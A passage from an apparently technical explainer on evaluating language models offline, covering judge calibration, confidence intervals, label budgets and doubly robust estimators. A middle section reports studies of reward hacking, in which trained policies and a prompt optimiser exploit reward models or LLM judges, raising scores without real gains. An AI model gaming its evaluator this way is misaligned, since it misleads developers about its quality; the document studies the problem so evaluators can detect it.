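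The average also runs over the target policy's responses, whereas the reward model learned from the logging policy's. Suppose that in the three-response example the reward model predicts 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, both correct, but 0.5 for C instead of 0.9, having seen few Cs. The estimate is

0.20 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.51,

while the true value is 0.71. The error of −0.4 on C affects half of the target policy's responses and produces a bias of −0.20. On the logs, where C is rare, the same error averages only −0.02, so a test on held-out logged responses would make the reward model look almost unbiased.

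Drawing more fresh samples does not noticeably reduce the error. The predictions have a standard deviation of 0.07 over the target policy's responses, so the standard error of their mean is 0.007 with 100 samples and 0.0007 with 10,000, but the root mean squared error is 0.20 in both cases. Plain importance sampling had an error of 0.19 with 100 logs, but more logs would have reduced it.

The reward model ranks the two policies correctly, with the old one at 0.455 and the new one at 0.51. But the estimated improvement is 0.055, less than a quarter of the true 0.235.

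The direct method still has the overlap problem, because its bias can be written as an average over the logs of importance weight × (r̂ − r). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bias is at most the reward model's root mean squared error on the logs times the square root of the average squared weight. In the example, this bound is 0.089 × 2.33 = 0.21, just above the actual bias of 0.20. For 500-token responses and policies 0.01 nats per token apart, the second factor is about 150. If the reward model's root mean squared error on the logs is 0.1, the bound is about 15, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

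So accuracy on the logs can't by itself justify the estimate, which also assumes that the reward model generalises to the new model's responses. That assumption is often reasonable, since a reward model gives similar scores to two phrasings of the same answer, while importance weights treat them as unrelated responses. But Dudík and colleagues warn that the reward model is fitted without knowledge of the target policy, and may be most accurate for actions that policy rarely takes.

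### Why raw scores are on the wrong scale

Reward models fitted to ratings make predictions on the same scale as the ratings. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) also clips its reward models' predictions to the range from 0 to 1. A language model prompted for a score from 0 to 100 has not been fitted to the ratings, so a score of 80 need not correspond to an average rating of 0.8.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared scores from 33 judge configurations with 4,501 human ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks. The raters had experience in the relevant occupation and used a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. Every configuration ordered the responses better than chance, but every one had the wrong average, and 29 of the averages were too low. The raters accepted 61.1 percent of the responses, while the acceptance rates implied by the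 judges' scores ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent.

A judge's accuracy in ranking pairs of responses did not indicate how accurate its average score was. Two judges with almost the same pairwise accuracy, 0.595 and 0.596, had average scores 4.4 points apart. Only one worker rated each response, so the ratings are noisy, but independent noise averages out and can't explain a consistent offset.

Multiplying all scores by a positive number and adding a constant changes their average without changing their order. Scores from reward models trained on comparisons are even harder to convert to labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, and a single conversion from score to label can only average over these shifts.

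### Calibration step by step

Calibration learns the conversion from a small labelled sample. Landesberg and Narayan use a procedure whose simplest version has four steps:

1. Draw a random slice of the scored responses, typically 5 to 25 percent, and obtain ground-truth labels for it.
2. Fit a map f from score to label by isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function with the smallest squared error.
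3. Apply f to the score of every fresh response from the target policy.
4. Average the results.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) requires that items in the labelled slice be drawn independently, each with a known probability of selection, and that their human labels be valid. An evaluator may label uncertain cases more often, but must then weight each label by the inverse of its selection probability.

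Suppose six labelled responses have judge scores of 55, 62, 70, 78, 85 and 91, and labels of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. Isotonic regression fits values that never fall as the score rises. The labels fall twice, from 0.5 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 0.8, so the procedure replaces each of those pairs with its average, which gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.85 and 0.85. If averaging created a new fall, the procedure would merge more neighbours. Merging preserves the total, so the fitted values always have the same mean as the labels, which is 0.55 here.

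A new response with a score of 66 gets 0.4, and one with a score of 98 gets 0.85 because the map is flat above the highest labelled score. This flatness could cap the estimated value of a much better model. Landesberg and Narayan advise against reporting an absolute value when more than 5 percent of scores fall outside the labelled range and the map is flat at its ends.

The range of scores can shrink inside the labelled region too. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three language models scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel did. Isotonic maps fitted to the panel's scores removed the average offset by raising the models' scores, but the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores ended up closer together.

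Calibration preserves the mean only for the policy whose responses have labels. In the three-response example, the reward model wrongly scores C (0.5) below B (0.6). With unlimited labels from the logging policy, isotonic regression assigns both the value (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9) / 0.30 = 0.65. The calibrated average on the logs is then 0.475, the true value. For the target policy, the calibrated average is 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.60, which removes nearly half of the bias but leaves −0.11. With labels on the target policy's own responses, the merged value would be 0.79 and the estimate would be 0.71, the true value for that policy.

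### Length, thresholds and yes-or-no labels

Judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality. Suppose that, among labelled responses with a score of 80, short ones have an average label of 0.7, long ones have an average of 0.5, and the two are equally common. A map from score to label that ignores length assigns 0.6 to both. If nine-tenths of the new model's responses at that score are long, the true average label for those responses is 0.52.

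Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend a two-stage map. A flexible regression first combines score and length into one index, and isotonic regression then maps the rank of that index to the label. The second stage preserves the slice's mean regardless of what the first stage does. The first stage can include other features, but each one increases the number of labels needed. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) raises the same issue for panels of judges, where adding a judge is worthwhile only if there are enough labels to learn what it contributes.

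The calibration map must also predict the quantity the evaluator wants to report. Lyu and Thompson calibrated judges to the mean rating and then counted how many calibrated scores reached 7. The typical error in the share of acceptable responses was 10.7 percentage points, because predictions of a mean are less spread out than individual ratings. Calibrating directly to the probability of a rating of at least 7 cut the overall error to 0.1 points or less. However, a constant fitted to the labels without a judge did about as well, so having no average bias after calibration doesn't show that a judge is informative.

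If both the judge and the label say only "correct" or "incorrect", the map has two values. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe the resulting estimator as "impute-then-average". They compare this family of methods with the older Rogan–Gladen correction, which works in the opposite direction. It estimates how often the judge passes correct answers (q1) and fails incorrect ones (q0), and then solves for the true share of correct answers from the share p that the judge passes:

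θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

The choice between the map learned on the old model's answers and the Rogan–Gladen correction matters when the new model is better than the old one. Suppose the judge passes 90 percent of correct answers (q1 = 0.9) and fails 70 percent of incorrect ones (q0 = 0.7), and the old model is right half the time. The judge then passes 60 percent of the old model's answers. Of the answers it passes, 75 percent are correct, and of those it fails, 12.5 percent are. If the new model is right 80 percent of the time and q1 and q0 stay the same, the judge passes 78 percent of its answers. The map then estimates the new model's accuracy as 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct value of 0.80.

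Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern with real preference data. When only 30 percent of the calibration labels were positive, against 51 percent in the test data, their calibrated estimate was 0.14 too low, while Rogan–Gladen stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. But Rogan–Gladen divides by q0 + q1 − 1, which is small for a weak judge, and this magnifies sampling error. With matched data, its intervals were nine times as wide as those of the calibrated estimate. It also gives wrong estimates if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot than the old model's, which is one of several ways a judge's error can depend on the policy.

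### Intervals that include the error in the map

A calibrated estimate is uncertain because the prompts are a sample and because the map comes from a limited number of labels. With n scored responses and m labels,

Var(V_DM) ≈ σ²_eval / n + σ²_cal / m.

Here σ²_eval is the variance of the calibrated scores, and σ²_cal measures how much the estimate depends on which labels the evaluator happened to collect. For binary labels, Chen and colleagues derive formulas that also have separate terms for scored and labelled items.

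Evaluators often ignore the second term, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that most report no interval. Suppose an evaluator has 5,000 fresh responses and labels for a random 250 of them. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the calibrated scores explain a quarter of the labels' variance, then the calibrated scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the labels scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.26.

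If the calibration map were known exactly, the standard error would be 0.15 / √5,000 = 0.002. But a different set of 250 labels would have produced a somewhat different map, which would shift all the calibrated scores together. This adds a standard error of about 0.26 / √250 = 0.016, bringing the combined standard error to 0.017. A 95 percent interval that ignores the error in the map is ±0.004 and would contain the true value only about 20 percent of the time. Including that error widens the interval to ±0.032, and scoring ten times as many responses would barely narrow it.

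The second term grows when the labels come from the old model and the new model's scores fall where those labels are sparse. If the scores form three bands with the same proportions as A, B and C, only about 12 of the 250 labels determine the map for half of the new responses. The calibration part of the standard error then rises from 0.016 to 0.038.

A bootstrap that refits the map captures both sources of error. It treats the data in hand as the population and imitates the whole procedure:

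1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data, keeping each prompt's responses, scores and labels together.
2. Refit the map on the labels in this resample.
3. Compute the estimate with the refitted map.
4. Repeat 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

Skipping the second step would reproduce the narrow interval, since every repetition would use the same map. Refitting the isotonic regression takes very little computation.

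Landesberg and Narayan also correct a small bias caused by fitting the map to the same labelled responses it is applied to. They add the average difference between label and prediction on the slice, using a map fitted without a response's prompt to predict that response's label. With 5 percent of responses labelled, their intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when they treated the map as known.

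Bootstrapping cannot detect an error that the labels don't reveal. If only the old model's responses are labeled, every resample leads to the same error about the new model. In the three-response example, the bootstrap interval would narrow around 0.60 as the data grew.

### Dividing the budget between labels and scores

When the labels are on the target policy's own responses, a judge reduces the number of labels needed by less than its low price suggests. In the example with 250 labels, averaging the labels alone would give a standard error of 0.019, and adding the 5,000 judge scores reduces it to 0.017. Even with unlimited scores, the standard error falls by at most a fraction 1 − √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the label variance that the calibrated scores explain. The best judge that Lyu and Thompson tested had an R² of 0.085, which limits the reduction to about 4 percent. They also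 cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of labels needed.

For a fixed budget, Landesberg and Narayan derive the best ratio of labels to scores by minimising the variance formula above:

m / n = √(c_S / c_Y) × √(σ²_cal / σ²_eval),

where c_S is the cost of a score and c_Y the cost of a label. At the optimum, the labels' share of the spending equals the map's share of the variance. In their experiments a label cost about 16 times as much as a score, and with 50 labels for 1,000 responses the map accounted for about 90 percent of the variance. Labels made up only 44 percent of the spending, so the study had bought too few. The formula recommends labelling 17 percent of the responses instead of 5. At the ratio of about 130 between human and machine judgements in Banerjee and colleagues' estimates,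 it would recommend about 6 percent, if the variances were the same.

The larger savings come from using one labelled slice for many policies. With five policies to score, the best slice is √5 times as large relative to the number of prompts, but the evaluator pays for it only once. Landesberg and Narayan estimate that labelling every response from five policies to 5,000 prompts costs $55, compared with $4.05 for judge scores and one shared slice of 250 labels. This saving depends on the same map being right, on average, for all five policies.

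## When the reward model's error depends on the policy

A calibration map that is right on average for the old model can be wrong for the new one even on the same prompts, because the new model writes differently. Landesberg and Narayan distinguish this problem from a change in the prompts, which an evaluator can rule out by reusing the prompt set.

Suppose a calibrated reward model scores plain prose 0.05 too low and responses with headings and bullet points 0.15 too high. If the old model uses that formatting in a quarter of its responses, the average error is 0.75 × (−0.05) + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0, and no test on its responses will show a bias in the mean. If the new model uses it in three quarters of its responses, the average error is 0.10. With true values of 0.70 for the old model and 0.65 for the new one, the estimates would be 0.70 and 0.75, which reverses the ranking.

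### Where the differences come from

One source of this dependence is a kind of response that the old model rarely gave, like C in the three-response example. For instance, the new model may ask clarifying questions where the old model always answered.

Length and style can cause errors even when the reward model has learned a rule that holds in its training data. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of training data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns this rule, which fails for answers longer than any in the data. They mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable. A calibration map that includes length corrects a length bias that appears in the labelled responses, but not one that begins at lengths beyond their range. It also doesn't correct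 for features the evaluator left out, such as a confident tone.

The error can also depend on the policy when a model judges its own output. Landesberg and Narayan had GPT-4o-mini judge its own solutions to short Python exercises, with unit tests as the ground truth. The mean residual was −0.065, so the calibrated scores were too high by that amount on average. They attribute this to self-preference, but another possibility is that a model that misreads an exercise when solving it misreads it again when judging. Either way, a calibration map learned from another model's code would not correct the error.

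Scores can also fall outside the range that the labels cover. Suppose a fifth of the new model's responses score above every labelled response, and the flat end of the map assigns them all 0.85. If higher scores mean better responses, the true average for these responses lies between 0.85 and 1, so the overall estimate is at most 0.03 too low. But if the new model has learned to produce text that the judge overrates, their true average could be as low as zero, and the overall estimate could be as much as 0.17 too high.

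### Training against the same reward model

The reward model's error is likely to depend on the policy when developers train a model to maximise a reward model's score and then use the same reward model to evaluate it. Training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including those that score highly because the reward model overrates them.

The effect can be written exactly for an idealised form of training. Maximising the score minus a KL penalty, with no limits on the policy, gives

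π_λ(y | x) ∝ π0(y | x) × exp(λ r̂(x, y)),

where λ measures the training pressure and is larger when the penalty is smaller. Let e = r̂ − r be the reward model's error. The direct method's bias is the average of e over the responses of π_λ. Differentiating that average for a given prompt yields

d(bias) / dλ = Cov(e, r̂),

with the covariance taken over the current policy's responses. The bias therefore grows as long as high scores and overestimates go together. If the errors are independent of the true rewards, the covariance equals the variance of the errors, which is never negative.

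Suppose the true rewards of π0's responses and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. At a KL divergence of 2 nats, the predicted gain over π0 is 2.24, the true gain is 1.79 and the bias is 0.45. At 8 nats all three double, because they grow with the square root of the KL divergence. The bias is therefore always a fifth of the predicted gain. Gao and colleagues derive the same proportion, Var(error) / (Var(reward) + Var(error)), and call the effect regressional Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

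In principle, calibration would remove this part of the bias. If the map gave the correct average label at every score for each prompt, the estimate would be unbiased for a policy that favoured responses purely by their scores. In practice, the evaluator has too few labels among the high-scoring responses that such a policy favours. The winner of a best-of-1,000 selection typically scores in the top 0.1 percent of the base model's responses, and a random sample of 250 labelled base responses has a 78 percent chance of containing none from that top 0.1 percent.

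### Measurements of proxy and true reward

Gao and colleagues found that the true reward eventually falls, whereas in the normal model it keeps rising, only more slowly than predicted. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then declined.

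With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger reward models and more training data reduced this loss. The best-of-n formula, proposed from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

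Scoring these policies with the proxy would give the proxy curve, so the direct method's bias is the gap between the proxy and gold curves. This gap is widest for the policies that score highest on the proxy. Its size cannot be determined from the KL divergence alone, because reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-n at a much larger KL divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

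*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length in training did not reduce overoptimization in that study and may have made it worse.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the usual remedy of collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses and retraining the reward model. They used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and much smaller policies and proxy reward models. In the first round, the gold score turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores had narrowed. Combining the preference data from all rounds worked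 best. Improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design tested. New labels reduce the bias because they train the reward model on the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In its model, the achievable true gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. The paper tests the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gold reward with error-free labels, and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of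 the curve is less certain than its slow growth. By the formula, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling on true gain by only 40 percent.

Their proof also provides a rough check on a reward model's estimates. If the true rewards of π0's responses are normal with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of π0 can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. In the example above, the limit at 2 nats is 2.0, so the predicted gain of 2.24 must be wrong. The check catches only large errors, since many biased estimates fall below the limit.

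Language models prompted as judges have the same weakness. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They compared the judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. On the untrained model's medical answers, the GPT-4o-mini judge wrongly credited about 10 percent of all criteria. All three stronger models rejected 39 percent of the criteria it newly credited at the first check during training, and 65 percent by the end. The science figures rose from 63 to 75 percent. These shares count only new credits, so they are not directly comparable with the 10 percent, but an audit of the untrained model would have given little warning of them.

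With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share was 15 to 21 percent in medicine and 19 to 28 percent in science, and did not trend upward. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) likewise reports that weaker judges within a model family are exploited faster. Policy size seems to matter less. Gao and colleagues saw nearly the same gap for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same rise of about 25 points in medicine at 7, 14 and 32 billion.

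A high training score can reflect either real progress or exploitation of the reward model. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies reached nearly the maximum reward whether or not the judge used in training reasoned before scoring. When a stronger judge evaluated them, the policies trained with reasoning judges had improved, while those trained with non-reasoning judges showed severe reward hacking.

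Changing the judge for the final evaluation helps only if the new judge makes different mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on its own judgements of its answers to school mathematics problems, with no reference solutions. In one run, the share of answers it passed rose from 65 to 81 percent, while the share that were correct went from 24 to 23 percent. An evaluator who measured the judge's offset before training and subtracted it afterwards would report about 40 percent correct. A judge from another model family also passed more of the wrong answers, 62 percent after training compared with 35 percent before. Two of the five runs showed no inflation, and the inflation nearly vanished with a verifier that solved each problem before it was shown the answer.

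Exploitation can occur without changing a model's parameters. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automated optimiser rewrote the prompt of a defect-detection system. The optimiser found keywords that the judge favoured and wrapped every explanation in them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's accuracy at finding defects did not change.

### Reweighting the reward model's training data

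Collecting new labels is the direct remedy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a way to manage without them. They keep the old labelled pairs but fit the reward model with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For a pair y1 and y2, the weight on its training loss is

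w = [π(y1 | x) / π0(y1 | x)] × [π(y2 | x) / π0(y2 | x)].

The probability that a rater prefers y1 cancels, because it depends on the two responses and not on which policy wrote them.

Reweighting matters when a reward model cannot fit the true reward everywhere. In the three-response example, isotonic calibration could not fit both B and C, so fitting it to the logs gave them a shared value of 0.65. Importance weights would raise that value to 0.79, as would labels on the new model's own responses, and this would remove the bias. With enough data, a reward model flexible enough to fit every response would not need the weights.

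Reweighting pairs increases variance more than ordinary importance sampling does. In the example, weighting single responses leaves an effective sample size of 18 percent, so weighting pairs leaves 0.18², or about 3 percent. Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on the reweighted model's excess error that is proportional to the largest weight, which can be extremely large for long text. The method also requires the original policy's probability for every response in the training data.

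In a two-dimensional toy problem, where the raw weights are manageable, three rounds of reweighting and further training brought the policy close to the optimum, while standard training stalled. The language model experiments again used a gold reward model as the rater and measured how often it preferred a policy's output to a reference text. The main task was summarising Reddit posts.

| Model and task | Standard training | With corrected reward model, 3 rounds |
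|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others are single runs. With GPT-4.1 nano as the rater instead of the gold model, the win rate for summaries rose from 57.0 to 70.4 percent.

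The importance weights probably did not cause these gains. The method also moves the reference point of the KL penalty to the latest policy in each round. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 percent, while the full method reached 68.6 percent after two rounds and 71.7 percent after three. Ackermann and colleagues also made the weights nearly equal to control the variance. They replaced π0's probability in the denominator with a mixture that contains 10 percent of the current policy, which caps the ratio at 10, and then raised the ratio to the power 0.001, so no weight can exceed 1.0023. Even a pair that is 10²⁰ times less likely under the new policy than under the old gets a weight of about 0.955, so the weighting barely changes the reward model's training data.

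Stronger weighting did not clearly help. Without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent, against 64.4 for standard training. The ablations do not include a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would show whether the gain came from the weighting or from the retraining. A newly trained reward model makes different random errors from the first, and that alone may stop a policy from exploiting the old ones. The experiments also measure how good the trained policies are, not how accurately the corrected reward model estimates their value. For evaluation, the idea is sound where the weights are usable, but importance sampling would already work fairly well there.

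### Testing whether the mean residual is zero

A small number of labels on the new model's own responses can show whether an estimate is badly off. The residual is the label minus the prediction, so its average over the target policy's responses is the direct method's bias with the sign reversed. Landesberg and Narayan turn this into a test, for which they recommend about 50 to 200 labels per policy:

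1. Draw a random sample of the target policy's responses to the evaluation prompts.
2. Label them with the same ground-truth source that the map was fitted to.
3. Subtract each response's calibrated score from its label.
4. Divide the mean of these residuals by its standard error, and reject the map for this policy if the result is too far from zero.

The table below shows the test's precision if the labels scatter around the calibrated scores with a standard deviation of 0.26, as in the earlier budget example. The last column is the chance that the test detects a true bias of 0.05 at the 5 percent significance level.

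| Labels | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.037 | ±0.072 | 27% |
| 100 | 0.026 | ±0.051 | 49% |
| 200 | 0.018 | ±0.036 | 78% |

The test reliably catches large failures, such as the deliberately unhelpful policy in Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark. But with 100 labels it misses a bias of 0.05 about half the time, and developers often choose between models that differ by less than that. When a policy passes, it is therefore better to report an interval for the remaining bias than to declare the map valid. When Landesberg and Narayan test several policies, they also divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms, but with four policies it lowers the chance of detecting a bias of 0.05 from 49 percent to 28 percent, so the stricter threshold is the wrong choice when the danger is an undetected bias.

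If a policy fails the test, they advise refitting the map with labels from that policy or declining to report an absolute value. They prefer not to rely by default on adding the mean residual to the estimate, but this is a good correction for the average value, especially if the evaluator decides to apply it before seeing the test result. With 100 labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.026, compared with 0.030 for the average of the labels alone.

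Even a precise pass shows only that the mean residual is close to zero. If the reward model scores programming answers 0.08 too high and everything else 0.08 too low, and half the prompts are about programming, the mean residual is zero, but a company that deploys the model only for programming would still be misled. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in each tenth of the score range. This needs many more labels, because splitting 200 into ten groups leaves an interval of about ±0.11 in each. A pass is also not evidence about the next version of the model, particularly if its developers keep training against the same reward model, and raters' standards can drift over time.

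The labels themselves may miss part of what makes an answer good. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even when a strong judge supplied the reward during training, judges given the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise than the original's. If the labels are based on those criteria, the residuals could average zero while overall quality falls.

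### Choosing the best of many candidates

The highest of several estimates can be too high even when each one is unbiased. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model and estimates the value of each by rating 100 of its responses, with a standard error of 0.03. If every version has a true value of 0.70, the highest of the 20 estimates will average about 0.756, because the version with the highest estimate is the one whose sample happened to score best.

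Real differences between the candidates reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036, and the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.767. Only 0.02² / (0.02² + 0.03²), or 31 percent, of that lead is real, so the winner's true value averages 0.721. The winner is still a better choice than a random candidate, but its reported value is on average 0.047 too high. This is the same arithmetic as Gao and colleagues' formula for optimising against a noisy proxy, applied to whole policies instead of responses.

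To correct this, the developer can rate a new sample of the winner's responses and report only the new average. Another 100 labels would give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.03, and would add 5 percent to the 2,000 labels already bought. If no more labels are available, the developer can set some aside before choosing. Selecting with 50 labels per version and keeping 50 for the report lowers the winner's expected true value from 0.721 to 0.716, which is a small loss for an unbiased estimate, but it raises the estimate's standard error to 0.042.

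The held-out sample must consist of ground-truth labels, because scoring new responses with the same reward model would reproduce its error. A reward model can score enough responses to make sampling noise negligible, but its bias may still differ between candidates. If those biases have a standard deviation of 0.03, the calculation above applies unchanged, and the winner will tend to be a candidate that the reward model overrates. An error that all the candidates share, such as a map that is too high everywhere, does not affect the choice but does affect the reported value.

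Selection also makes judges look better than they are. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until it agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed 51.9 percent of the time.

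## Doubly robust estimators: correcting the reward model with logged errors

The direct method is wrong by the reward model's average error on the new model's responses, and labelled logs hold some evidence about that error. For every logged response, an evaluator can compare the reward model's prediction with a real label. A doubly robust estimator averages these residuals with importance weights, which estimates the mean residual on the target policy's responses, and adds the result to the direct method's estimate:

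V_DR = (1/N) × Σ r̂(x_j, y_j′) + (1/n) × Σ w_i × [r_i − r̂(x_i, y_i)].

The first sum runs over N fresh responses from the target policy and the second over n labelled responses from the logging policy. The evaluator also needs both policies' probabilities for the logged responses.

Statisticians developed the doubly robust estimator for incomplete data. Dudík and colleagues, who brought it to policy evaluation, give the example of a survey that some people don't answer. A pollster can model who responds and reweight the answers, or predict the missing answers from age, sex and income. The doubly robust estimator does both and needs only one of the models to be right. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) applies the estimator to language models, using texts that readers rated numerically.

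### Why one correct part is enough

Let w be the correct importance weight and ŵ the weight the evaluator actually uses. Let E_π be the average over prompts and the target policy's responses, and E_0 the average over prompts and the logging policy's. Over endless repetitions the estimate averages E_π[r̂] + E_0[ŵ(r − r̂)], and the true value is E_π[r]. Importance sampling rests on the identity E_π[f] = E_0[w f], which holds for any function f of the prompt and response. Applying it to r̂ − r gives

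bias = E_π[r̂ − r] − E_0[ŵ(r̂ − r)] = E_0[(w − ŵ)(r̂ − r)].

The bias is the average product of the weight error, w − ŵ, and the reward model error, r̂ − r. If either error is zero for every response, the bias is zero, however large the other error is.

Dudík and colleagues express the same product using the logging policy's probabilities. If the evaluator uses π̂0 in place of π0, the bias is the average of (1 − π0/π̂0) × (r̂ − r) over the target policy's responses. In the three-response example, the reward model scores C at 0.5 instead of 0.9. If the evaluator also uses 0.06 instead of 0.05 for C's logging probability, the bias is 0.5 × (1/6) × (−0.4) ≈ −0.03, compared with −0.20 for the direct method and −0.075 for importance sampling with the same wrong probability.

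A larger error in the weights can make the correction harmful. If the recorded probability of C were 0.02, the bias would be +0.30, which is worse than leaving the reward model uncorrected. The temperature mistake in the importance sampling section made a response's recorded probability 11,000 times too small, which would make that response's contribution to the correction 11,000 times too large.

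The first half of the proof also requires that any text the language model can produce had some chance of being shown to readers. Lin and colleagues argue that the weights are always right for crowdsourced ratings, because whoever assigns texts to readers knows each text's probability, and they don't expect lack of overlap to be a problem in practice. But if readers get texts at random from a fixed corpus, every text outside it has a probability of zero, and a language model rarely reproduces a text from the corpus word for word. The weights then average close to zero instead of 1, and the correction covers almost none of the model's output.

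The proof also assumes the reward model is fixed before the evaluator sees the logs. A reward model that had memorised the logged labels would have zero residuals on the logs, so the correction would be zero regardless of its errors on new responses. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies to ratings of AI systems. The evaluator divides the logs into several parts, computes the residuals in each part with a reward model fitted to the other parts, and averages the results.

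### The example with 100 logs and with 20

The reward model in the example is right about A and B, so only C has a residual, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Each C in a log of 100 adds 10 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.04 to the estimate. The log contains five Cs on average, so the expected correction is 0.20, which raises the direct method's 0.51 to the true value of 0.71.

Each C in the log adds 0.04 to the doubly robust estimate, and the number of Cs has a standard deviation of 2.2, so the estimate has a standard error of 0.09. With importance sampling, each C added 0.09 and the standard error was 0.19. Each C adds less here because the reward model already accounts for part of C's reward.

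A bad enough reward model makes the doubly robust estimate more sensitive to each logged response than the importance sampling estimate is. If C's true reward were 0.1 and the reward model predicted 0.9, each C would move the doubly robust estimate by 0.08 and the importance sampling estimate by only 0.01. *Estimators*, a documentation page for off-policy evaluation software, warns that the doubly robust estimator can have a larger error than importance weighting when the reward model is wrong.

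With only 20 logs, each C adds 0.20, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many Cs there are:

| Cs in the log | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 38% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.91 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.11 or higher |

The estimator is still unbiased, but in more than a third of logs it returns exactly the direct method's wrong answer. The residuals in those logs don't reveal the problem, because they are all zero, and so is a standard error calculated from them. The only warning is the average weight, which is about 0.53 in a log without C but should be close to 1.

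Noisy ratings add an error that no reward model can remove. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, split the estimator's mean squared error into parts from noise in the rewards, differences between contexts, and the reward model's errors. A better reward model reduces only the last part. If the noise in the example's ratings has a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error with 100 logs is 0.11, and a perfect reward model would only reduce it to 0.07.

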